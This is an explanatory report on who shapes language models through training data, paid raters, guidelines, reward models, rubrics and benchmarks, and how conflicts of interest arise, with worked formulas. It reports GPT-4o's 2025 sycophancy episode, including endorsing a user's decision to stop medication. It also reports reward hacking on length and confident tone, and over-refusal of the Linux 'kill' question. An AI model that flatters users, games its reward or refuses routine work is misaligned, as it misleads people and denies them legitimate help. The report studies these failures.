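# Who shapes AI through raters, rubrics and curated data, and how their conflicts of interest are handled

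## Who decides what in AI training and testing

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in some words, calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on these models. The companies that build the models, called developers here, first train a model, which means that a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output improves by some measure. They then test the model by asking it questions and scoring its answers.

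People choose the material used to train and test AI systems. They pick the training text, write sample answers, judge which of two replies is better, draft the scoring rubric and set the tests. Many of them have an interest in how the model turns out, because they sell it, fund it, regulate it or earn their wages from the work. How far each of them can shift a system's behaviour or test score, and what happens when the person judging also stands to gain, depends on where in the process they make their choices.

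The question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" can illustrate every stage of the process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training methods, contrasts a plain answer to this question with a richer one.

### From raw text to something that answers

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict each next fragment. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. Lambert gave one of Meta's base models the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a series of unrelated scraps of web text. A base model given the sleep question might continue with three more questions, as on a forum page.

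People choose which text a model is trained on and how heavily each source counts. According to Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia up to six times more than on other datasets because it considered Wikipedia better material. For the sleep question, it matters whether the text contains more medical reviews or more supplement advertising. Outsiders can seldom check these choices. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a fully open model, notes that anyone can download most comparable models, but that their pretraining text and full recipe are undisclosed or only partly documented.

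The developer next collects requests paired with good replies and continues the same next-fragment training on those pairs alone (supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning). The model then answers the sleep question, perhaps with advice close to Lambert's plain answer, which is to keep a regular bedtime, avoid late caffeine, and keep the bedroom quiet and dark. In the early systems, raters wrote these examples. Raters are workers whom developers pay to write, compare or score AI answers, and they followed written instructions on what counts as good, called rater guidelines. The survey *Large Language Models* (2026) lists two weaknesses of this early method: the raters do not represent the wider public, and the data is almost entirely English.

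Lambert reports that models now write most of the examples used at this stage, because strong models produce better examples at scale than most human writers can. People still choose which model to copy, which questions to ask it and which of its answers to discard.

### Comparisons, and the score they become

Judging which of two answers is better is easier than writing the ideal one, so the developer has the model produce two answers to the sleep question and asks a rater to pick. One might be the plain answer. The other might be Lambert's richer version, with headings, a fixed waking time, morning light, and advice to see a clinician if the trouble persists. The recorded picks make up the preference data. The rater chooses between the answers, but other people have already decided which two to compare and what the guidelines say about length, tone and mentions of a doctor.

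Developers often buy rater work, rubrics or datasets from a company called a data vendor. Lambert, who has built such training teams, describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. After signing, the buyer and vendor agree on the instructions together, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

A person cannot sit beside the computer and judge millions of answers, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' picks. It gives every answer a number. The usual link between numbers and picks is the Bradley-Terry model:

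P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here a and b are two answers to the same question, and P is the probability that a rater prefers a. r_a and r_b are the answers' scores, or rewards, and exp means the constant 2.718... raised to the power in the brackets. P depends only on the gap between the scores, r_a − r_b. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted percentages fit the raters' recorded picks as closely as possible.

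The formula gives each answer one score and has no term for who is judging. If young raters like the long sleep answer and older ones dislike it, the reward model treats their disagreement as noise around a single true value. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and a perfectly flexible reward model, the scores rank answers by how often each beats a randomly drawn rival. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. It favours answers that few people object to over answers that some love and others hate, so a blunt reply telling people to stop taking sleeping pills would probably score lower.

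Two further technical decisions change the outcome. Adding near-copies of one answer to the pool can move the scores, so whoever samples the candidate answers has some influence over the ranking. Many developers also reduce several raters' picks to a majority verdict before fitting a model, so a 55 to 45 split counts the same as a 95 to 5 split. Halpern and colleagues point out that this amounts to a different voting rule. Engineers who make these decisions may well not think of them as questions about voting.

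Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The model writes many answers to the sleep question, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen, and without the penalty the model can collapse onto a single high-scoring reply. If training reached the best possible balance of reward and penalty, the result would be:

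new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

The old probability is how often the starting model gave a particular answer, and r is that answer's reward. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one works out the right-hand side for every possible answer and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The Greek letter β (beta) is a positive number that the developer picks to set the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small β lets the reward dominate. (Halpern and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse, so their large β is everyone else's small one.)

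Under the two formulas together, a small majority among raters can become a much larger one in the model's answers. Suppose the starting model gives two sleep answers equally often, and six raters in ten prefer the one that mentions a clinician. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of about 0.41. With β at 1, the trained model gives the clinician answer 60% of the time, the same share as among the raters. With β at 0.1, it gives that answer 98% of the time. So a line in the guidelines that moves one rater in ten, from an even split to 60 to 40, could in theory determine which answer nearly every user reads.

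The starting point still matters. If the model had initially given the clinician answer only 1% of the time, the same rewards and β would raise that to about 37%. The choice of text and examples therefore still affects the model after the later stages. Real training only approximates the formula, so these figures mainly indicate the direction of the effect.

The reward score is also an imperfect measure of quality. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the score keeps rising during training while quality by other measures peaks and then falls. This happens because the model learns to produce features that the reward model scores highly, such as length or a confident tone, even though the raters never meant to ask for them. Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and trains on the raters' choices directly. It aims at the same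 optimum, so the raters' influence remains.

A program can check a sum or a piece of code and assign the reward. It cannot check sleep advice that way, so developers may use a rubric, which is a list of criteria (usually weighted) for scoring an answer. A rubric for the sleep question could add points for recommending a fixed waking time and for referring people with persistent trouble to a clinician, and deduct points for recommending a brand of supplement. An AI model, called a judge model, often applies the rubric. The people who write the criteria and set the weights decide what counts as good advice, and whoever picks the judge model decides how strictly the criteria are applied.

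To turn the model into a product, the developer writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and may add filters that block certain requests or replies. Either can quickly change the sleep answer without further training. Snoswell found that xAI, the maker of Grok, updated its published system prompts daily during a controversy over the chatbot's output.

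### Tests and rankings

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Its author decides whether to include the sleep question and what earns the mark. The author may also withhold some items or solutions from developers as a holdout set, so that nobody can train on them. Someone also chooses the harness, which is the software, tools and settings through which the model takes the test. A leaderboard ranks systems by their results or, in some cases, by public votes, and its operator decides which systems and versions appear.

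Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that developers build towards whatever the popular benchmarks measure because high rankings bring rewards such as praise, downloads, citations and public trust. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe a feedback loop in which buyers and investors use scores to decide where to put their money, the money goes to high scorers, and a high score becomes even more valuable. Their evidence is a map of the actors and a simulation with invented companies, which makes the loop plausible but does not measure its strength in the real market.

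### Who holds each decision

Dave and colleagues sort the actors in testing into six types: developers, evaluators, consumers, regulators, funders and the media. That list omits data vendors and raters, although they handle much of the training material. The table adds both and includes only actors who decide something directly.

| Who | What they decide | What they stand to gain | Effect on the sleep question |
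|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training text, rater guidelines, β, system prompt, which scores to publish | Sales, investment, prestige | Length and tone of the answer; when it mentions a clinician |
| Data vendor | Which raters to hire, how to schedule and check them | Larger and repeat contracts, famous customers | Who compares the two answers |
| Rater | Each single pick, score or example | Pay and further work | Which answer wins one comparison |
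| Benchmark author or outside evaluator | Items, answer key, scoring rule, holdout set | Citations, influence, sometimes fees from the developers under test | Whether advice to see a clinician earns a mark |
| Funder | Which developers, datasets and benchmarks get money | Financial return, or progress on a cause | Whether anyone tests sleep advice at all |
| Government | Which tests and disclosures the law requires | Public safety, political or strategic advantage | Whether the developer must prove accuracy before launch |

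The roles in the table differ greatly in power. One rater's pick is one record among thousands, and Branford and Kraft describe much of this work as precarious, with low and unstable pay. The person who writes the guidelines affects every pick. Vendors fall in between, and they do not always honor their contracts. Lambert reports that some delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. He is one practitioner and names no company, but his account shows that a developer can lose control of its data supply.

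Problems are most likely where one party appears in two rows of the table. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and then used its o3 model's FrontierMath score to help advertise the model. People who relied on the score had reason to want to know about the funding, whether or not it affected any results.

### What a conflict of interest is

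The term "conflict of interest" has a precise meaning in medical ethics, where doctors and researchers have long taken money from companies whose products they prescribe and study. Dennis Thompson set out the standard definition in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes his definition, which describes conditions under which a professional's judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest might be a patient's health for a doctor or sound results for a researcher, and the secondary interest is often money.

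In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, tightened Thompson's definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The committee replaced his reference to judgement that tends to be influenced with one to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. The new wording does not imply that the influence has already happened. A conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, so pointing one out is a judgement about the situation rather than the person in it.

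A secondary interest, such as a desire for money, promotion or recognition, is usually legitimate. The committee objects only when it outweighs the primary interest in a professional decision. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition, not because it corrupts more.

The committee does not simply ask whether the person was biased, because motives are nearly impossible to establish from outside and a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive. Many professional decisions are also close calls, with decent reasons on either side. Likewise, if a rater picks the longer of the two sleep answers, nobody can tell from that choice whether the rater was following the guidelines, honestly preferred it or wanted to please the client.

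The committee judges the severity of a conflict of interest by the likelihood of undue influence and the possible harm. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. By these criteria, a conflict in a clinical trial is more serious for the lead investigator than for a laboratory technician. By the same reasoning, a conflict is more serious for the author of a rubric than for a rater who applies it.

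The definition assumes a professional duty, so it needs some adapting before it applies to AI. A benchmark author has a fairly clear duty to measure accurately, and a rater has a duty to apply the guidelines honestly. A developer, however, is free to build a product to its own taste. It arguably takes on a comparable duty only when it asks others to rely on its judgement as impartial, for instance by publishing test scores for its own model.

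A legitimate design choice is therefore separate from a conflict of interest. OpenAI's decision to give Wikipedia extra weight was about quality, and one can disagree with it without suspecting anyone of divided loyalty. A guideline author who weighs helpfulness against caution in health answers is balancing two legitimate aims, which the Institute of Medicine committee would class as a conflict of obligation.

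Honest error is a separate problem. In 2023, some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, a routine computing task, because the word "kill" appeared in so many dangerous requests. The refusals made the products worse, and it is hard to see who could have gained from them.

Once a payment actually distorts a judgement, the committee stops treating the case as mainly a conflict of interest and treats it as another kind of offence, such as misconduct or a kickback, which calls for other procedures. Fraud requires deceit, so a vendor commits fraud if it knowingly invents customers to win business. Lambert reports that some data companies listed customers they had never worked with and, when challenged, said they "didn't know how that happened", which, if true, would make it carelessness rather than fraud.

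## How raters are hired, instructed and checked

AI developers can hire raters through several other companies. In Project Lily, OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to score ChatGPT's replies to real users. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that Crossing Hurdles recruits some of them and Mercor processes their pay. One contractor put the rate at more than $50 an hour. OpenAI also has contractors on other projects, and Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, cites an internal document indicating that the total could reach ten thousand or more.

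Developers and vendors cannot watch ten thousand raters individually, so they control the work through recruitment, a screening test, written guidelines, items with known answers, reviewers who check other raters, and dismissal. A developer's own preferences can enter at almost any of these steps. They enter most openly in the guidelines, but are easier to overlook in the screening test, which comes earlier.

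### Recruitment and the screening test

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier and much smaller version of this process in unusual detail. It explains how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. The numbers are out of date, but the same steps appear in the reports from 2026.

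Applicants flagged sensitive material in texts that the researchers had already labelled, and ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels and rankings. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, looking for an average of 6. Finally, applicants named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group and wanted a team whose members could together cover many groups. The cutoffs were soft, and the researchers acknowledged that the final selection was subjective.

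The ranking task selects applicants who share the researchers' taste. There is often no factually correct way to rank two decent answers, so an applicant passes by preferring what the researchers prefer. Screening for agreement is ordinary practice. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists raters' agreement with each other and with experts as two standard screening criteria. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a further selection in which researchers choose the best performers, for example those who agree with them most, as "super raters".

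An example with invented numbers shows how strongly a screening test can select for raters who share the researchers' views. Suppose half the applicants are cautious and like sleep advice that mentions a clinician, while the other half are blunt and find the mention tiresome. Nobody asks applicants about clinicians, but the researchers are cautious too, and cautious applicants agree with them on 80% of test items, compared with 65% for blunt applicants. If passing requires agreement on at least 15 of 20 items, about 80% of the cautious applicants pass and about 25% of the blunt ones do, which makes the team 77% cautious.

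Ouyang and colleagues partly tested whether screening mattered this much for InstructGPT. They hired extra raters from the same vendors, gave them no screening test and kept their work out of the training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. The check was also needed because the same 40 people had produced the training data and carried out the main evaluation, and a model trained to please them should do well when they grade it.

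The result is reassuring about the headline claim, but less so about finer judgments. The screened raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and a preference that strong would persist despite large differences in taste. It is harder to know whether screened and unscreened raters would agree when choosing between two good answers, one cautious and one blunt.

In a second experiment, the researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating the groups. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of what a reward model learns is therefore common to the raters, and only a little is specific to individuals. But every group had passed the same screening test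 and worked from the same guidelines, so the experiment cannot show whether the shared preferences are ones people generally hold or came from OpenAI.

InstructGPT's raters were also a narrow group. In an anonymous survey with 19 respondents, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. Around 96% of the data was in English. *RLHF Deciphered* cites research in which deployed models expressed views closer to those of Western audiences, despite the large share of Filipino and Bangladeshi raters in the survey. That research did not single out InstructGPT, so the comparison is loose. Still, it is a reason not to infer a model's opinions from its raters' nationalities alone, since the pretraining text, the choice of questions and the guidelines may also shape them.

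The small team of raters had a large effect. They preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The two fine-tuning stages of the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3. Changing a model's behavior through fine-tuning therefore takes far less computing than rebuilding the model.

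### What the guidelines ask for

Raters are paid to apply someone else's standard. Ouyang and colleagues write that their raters' preferences depended partly on the instructions, on being paid and on who gave them the job. The researchers wrote the guidelines and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They conclude that they aligned the model to their own preferences as well as the raters', and by proxy to OpenAI's.

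Their guidelines defined a good answer as helpful, truthful and harmless. When these qualities conflicted in the final evaluation, raters were normally to put truth and harmlessness first. They could choose the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and lending. For the training data, the researchers had told raters to put helpfulness first.

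The resulting model would usually do what a user asked even when this could cause harm, which the paper calls perhaps the model's greatest limitation. One would expect this from a model trained by raters who put helpfulness first, but the link is an inference. Testing it properly would require training a second model with the priorities reversed.

InstructGPT also hedged too much. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors and listed several, including the cannonball's density, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the cause was their instruction to raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning an honest admission of uncertainty. Raters may have rewarded answers that merely sounded unsure, and the reward model then learned to score such answers highly.

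The formulas for training show how far a single line in the guidelines could move a model. Let q be the share of raters who pick answer A over answer B, and let P be the reward model's predicted probability that a rater picks A. Training penalises the reward model by −ln P each time a rater picks A and by −ln(1 − P) each time a rater picks B, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average penalty is

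−[q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)]

and it is smallest when P equals q. A well-fitted reward model therefore reproduces the raters' actual split, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the gap between the two rewards must be

r_A − r_B = ln(q / (1 − q))

If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of A, the gap is ln 1.5, or 0.405. Suppose A is the sleep answer that mentions a clinician, and the developer adds a line asking raters to reward such referrals. If the split then becomes 80 to 20, the gap rises to ln 4, or 1.386.

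Reinforcement learning turns this gap into behaviour. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, then at the theoretical optimum

odds of A over B = (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

where β is the developer's setting for how closely the model must stay to its starting point. With β at 0.5 the exponent is 2, so training squares the raters' odds. Under the old guidelines the odds go from 1.5 to 2.25, and the model gives A 69% of the time. Under the new ones they go from 4 to 16, and it gives A 94% of the time. The line has moved the model almost all the way to one answer while a fifth of the raters still prefer the other.

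Guidelines also change during the work. OpenAI revised the InstructGPT instructions as its researchers gave feedback, removed inconsistencies and worked out what they wanted to measure. If a developer changes a guideline halfway through and keeps all the records, the reward model fits a mixture of judgments made under the two versions. In the example above, if half the picks split 60 to 40 and half split 80 to 20, the combined split is 70 to 30, and the model gives answer A 84% of the time, which matches neither version of the guidelines.

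### Project Lily

Shifting guidelines were one of the complaints about Project Lily, which 404 Media revealed in September 2026. For *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) saw instruction guides, message channels, real user prompts and the rating system. A contractor reads a ChatGPT user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of generated replies. IBTimes Australia reports that the scale runs from 1 to 7. OpenAI asked its raters in 2022 for an overall score on the same scale.

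One guide defines an excellent response as helpful and accurate, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Raters have considerable room to judge how much warmth is appropriate, though other rules narrow it. Contractors are told to mark down flattery, emojis, patronising tones, what the documents call "AI-speak", and claims to human experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like", and it may not introduce a recipe with "as a chef". OpenAI makes these decisions about ChatGPT's character, and contractors apply them when they rate individual replies.

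A reviewer told 404 Media that the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted each other. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have revised the guidelines often because it was correcting mistakes. But when guidelines contradict each other, two conscientious raters can follow different lines of the same document and give the same reply different scores, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the guidelines or carelessness caused the disagreement.

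The guide says assistance should be accurate, but Tom's Hardware reports that Lily's contractors do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Another team may well check the facts. If the Lily scores were used alone, a reply with a subtle error and a pleasant tone could score higher than a correct reply with a clumsy tone.

OpenAI draws the contractors' prompts from conversations on consumer accounts, where the setting that permits this is on by default, but off for business and education accounts. The contractors' idea of a typical request therefore comes mainly from private users who have not changed the setting. InstructGPT's prompts were similarly skewed, because they came from customers whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list, and the first names on that list came from OpenAI employees.

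### Political guidelines at xAI

xAI's instructions to Grok's raters, whom it calls tutors, covered more politically contested subjects than OpenAI's rules on flattery and emojis. Business Insider reported in February 2025, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, that xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Its training document defined wokeness as being aware of and attentive to important social facts and issues, especially racial and social justice.

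BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke* reprints the sample prompts, which included whether it is possible to be racist against white people and whether one may misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* reports that xAI instructed reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. The Pratt Perspective's *Grok AI*, a newsletter that summarises the leak at second hand, reports that tutors learned that the right answer to the question about racism was "a hard yes". If so, the guideline prescribed a conclusion, which goes further than telling raters what kind of reasoning to reward.

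Elon Musk, who founded xAI, describes the project differently. He has accused other companies of letting political correctness distort their models, and he wants xAI to have "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". On that view, the tutors were removing a bias that other companies had introduced. Either way, the guidelines are a design choice, and they would raise a conflict of interest only if xAI presented Grok as an impartial judge of questions in which its owner had a stake.

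It is very hard to tell how much the tutors changed Grok. A chatbot's answers depend on its system prompt as well as on the trained model. Tutors can influence only the model, and only when xAI trains it on their work, whereas an engineer can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon. If Grok gives more right-leaning answers in July than in February, the cause may be the tutors' work, a changed prompt, a new selection of training text, or a combination of these.

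In February 2025, a user posted screenshots of Grok 3's system prompt, which included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", VentureBeat reported. As far as anyone can tell, no tutors were involved. The instruction changed Grok's answers about xAI's founder, so it comes closer to a conflict of interest than anything in the tutor documents. In July, xAI temporarily took Grok offline after it praised Hitler. PolitiFact attributed Grok's blunders to both its training material and its instructions.

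The direction of a shift is not conclusive either. In *Grok Grok*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about why Grok 3 had not turned out more right-wing, one view is that xAI had been unable to overcome tendencies the model had picked up from internet text. A commenter finds this implausible, because getting a model to play a Republican is easy. He guesses that xAI had hardly tried, because Musk believed that other companies had deliberately trained their models to be "woke" and expected that leaving out this training would be enough. Both explanations are speculation, but both imply that the leanings were present before any tutor started work.

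An outsider can measure the system prompt's effect by asking one fixed version of the model the same questions under the old and new prompts. Asking two versions the same questions under the same prompt measures the combined effect of all the differences in their training. Isolating the tutors' effect would require two models that differ only in the tutors' data, which only xAI could make.

### How raters are checked and dismissed

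After hiring, project managers can continue to compare raters' answers with the researchers'. They can mix calibration items, which are comparisons with an agreed answer, into the ordinary queue and see who gets them wrong, or they can have several raters judge the same pair. Both methods measure agreement, which is ambiguous when the question is one of taste.

The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To see what that means, suppose every pair of answers were equally divisive and a share s of raters preferred the more popular one. Two random raters would then agree with probability

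s² + (1 − s)²

which equals 0.726 when s is about 0.84. Leaving ties aside, about one rater in six was in the minority on a typical pair, even in a team that OpenAI had selected for agreement. In earlier work on summaries, researchers had agreed with other researchers 73% of the time, so the raters were hardly less consistent than the experts. The tasks differed, but on these figures an average researcher might fail a strict 75% test marked by a colleague.

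A rule that drops raters with low agreement removes both careless raters and those who honestly disagree, and it pulls the data further towards the views of the people who wrote the answer key. Disagreement also often goes undetected. Because of cost, most InstructGPT comparisons went to only one rater each. Raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so one person's view of one request could enter the data 36 times without anyone else reviewing it.

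On the OpenAI projects of 2026, some contractors review the work of others, and one of their main tasks is to catch raters who have used a chatbot to do the job. Cox spoke to three of these contractors. One called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and reckoned that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Two said people had lost their jobs over it. Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said its contracts strictly forbid using language models and that it removes offenders immediately, though it has an incentive to sound strict because it sells human judgement.

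It is unclear how well the reviewers catch offenders. OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use detection software, because it is unreliable according to the internal document. They also can't use any AI of their own, including Grammarly and translation tools. Instead, they look for repeated words, certain punctuation habits such as heavy use of dashes, and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell a rater what made them suspicious, since that would teach others how to avoid detection. This approach is sensible, but a rater who naturally writes quickly and uses many dashes has no good way to contest an accusation. The published figures don't include the share of accusations that are wrong.

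A rater's speed is hard to interpret as a sign of chatbot use when the work itself is rushed. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* carries a Guardian report on raters for Google's AI products at a contractor called GlobalLogic. The raters choose which of two responses better fits the guidelines and rate any violations. One said that tightening constraints made her doubt the quality of her work. In 2023, a worker for Appen, another vendor, wrote to the US Congress that the pace would make Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, "faulty" and "dangerous". These complaints concern Google's suppliers, not OpenAI's, but they suggest why a tired rater might use a chatbot.

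Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and admitted to choosing responses at random or picking the worst one on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too, and added, "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

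The arithmetic supports the contractor's doubt. The table below uses the earlier case, in which honest raters prefer answer A by 80 to 20 and β is 0.5.

| Behaviour of the raters | Recorded share for A | Reward gap | A's share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose honestly | 80.0% | 1.386 | 94.1% |
| One in 200 reverses every pick | 79.7% | 1.368 | 93.9% |
| One in 10 picks at random | 77.0% | 1.208 | 91.8% |
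| One in 10 reverses every pick | 74.0% | 1.046 | 89.0% |

One saboteur among 200 raters lowers answer A's share of the picks by a fifth of a percentage point, if the saboteur's picks are spread evenly over the data. On a specialised subject that only three or four raters are qualified to judge, one saboteur could skew the results much more.

Raters who use AI pose a different problem, because their errors can all lean the same way. For example, people may be evenly divided between a long answer and a short one. If one rater in ten lets the same chatbot choose, and that chatbot always picks the longer answer, the recorded split becomes 55 to 45. With β at 0.5, the trained model gives the longer answer 60% of the time. Adding more raters does not help if the same proportion of them use the chatbot. The chatbot's developer then influences the training of another model, probably without knowing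 it.

### When users become the raters

However carefully a company selects and checks its raters, some of their preferences persist, including a liking for agreement. Flattering or over-agreeable behaviour in a chatbot is called sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a 2023 Anthropic study found that models trained on human preferences often favoured a convincingly written response that affirmed a common misconception over a more accurate one that contradicted the user. The finding concerns the reward, so the pressure towards sycophancy exists before any chatbot has gone through reinforcement learning.

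On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it on 29 April because the model had become far too agreeable. Users reported that it praised absurd business plans and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking their medication. In an explanation quoted in *SRC04-E01 — OpenAI Sycophancy Incident* (2026), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

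People who click these buttons are raters of a kind, but they have passed no screening test and read no guidelines, and nobody reviews their clicks. They also judge replies to their own questions, often about their own plans and opinions. Someone who asks about their own business idea has a much stronger personal reason than a paid rater to prefer the answer that calls it brilliant.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little weight such a signal needs. Suppose a frank reply competes with a flattering one and the developer adds the two rewards together:

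r = (1 − w) × r_main + w × r_thumbs

Here w is the weight given to users' clicks, from 0 to 1. The main reward is 0.405 higher for the frank reply, which corresponds to a 60 to 40 split, and the reward from clicks is 1.386 higher for the flattering one, which corresponds to 80 to 20. With β at 0.5, the model is frank 69% of the time when w is 0, 48% when w is 0.25 and 27% when w is 0.5. Flattery becomes more common than frankness once w passes about 0.23, even though the main reward is still higher for the frank reply and the paid raters' judgements have not changed.

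In its first statement on the rollback, quoted in part by Willison (2025), OpenAI also explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A click records how a reply felt at the moment of reading. The person who stopped taking medication might have judged the same reply differently a month later. These explanations come from the company that made the mistake, and outsiders cannot check them by repeating the training without the extra reward. But they fit the timing and the earlier evidence about which replies people prefer.

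Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a customer of OpenAI might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which is not necessarily what those people want. Any company whose product does better when users enjoy it faces the same temptation, and a developer that trains on its users' approval has a financial interest in what it is measuring. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the episode suggests that it set out to flatter anyone, and it withdrew the update within four days.

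Under Project Lily's rule against flattery, by contrast, paid contractors mark down replies that many users would have enjoyed. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) at the time of the rollback that targeted measures might bring small improvements. He thought that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes in how companies develop and train their models.

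## How rubrics and AI judges turn criteria into rewards

Project Lily's contractors apply OpenAI's rules on warmth, flattery and emojis by hand. A developer can also write such rules as a rubric and have a judge model apply them to every answer the model in training produces. Researchers call this rubric-based reinforcement learning and use it for open-ended subjects such as medicine and writing. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), its advantages include that people can read why an answer scored well and control which qualities training rewards.

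That control gives a rubric's author more direct influence over the model being trained than the author of rater guidelines has. Many raters apply the guidelines, and they may misread them or disagree, whereas a single judge model usually applies a rubric and can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

### From a checklist to a reward

Training starts from a request, such as the sleep question, and a rubric for it. The model writes a group of answers, typically eight or sixteen in recent experiments. The judge model scores each answer on every criterion, 1 if met and 0 if not. A formula combines these scores into one number per answer, which replaces the reward model's score.

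Shan and Shao write the reward as a weighted sum, r = Σ w_k × s_k. Most experiments also divide by the total weight, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1:

r = Σ (w_k × s_k) / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, s_k is the verdict on it, and Σ means the sum over all criteria. Some criteria describe a fault, such as recommending a brand of supplement. A common approach is to give the points for these when the fault is absent.

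Suppose a rubric for the sleep question has three criteria about what to include, each weighted 3, and one about accuracy, weighted 1. Answer A includes everything but contains an error, while Answer B is accurate but leaves out the caffeine advice.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fixed waking time | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Advises against late caffeine | 3 | 1 | 0 |
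| Refers persistent trouble to a clinician | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains no false statement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 9/10 | 7/10 |
| Reward if accuracy weighs 5 | | 9/14 | 11/14 |

With the original weights, the inaccurate answer (A) wins. If the author raises the accuracy weight to 5, the accurate answer (B) wins 11/14 to 9/14. A gets 9 points whatever the accuracy weight is, and B gets 6 plus that weight, so the two tie when the weight is 3.

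The next step can magnify a small difference in weights. Many developers of these methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − μ) / σ

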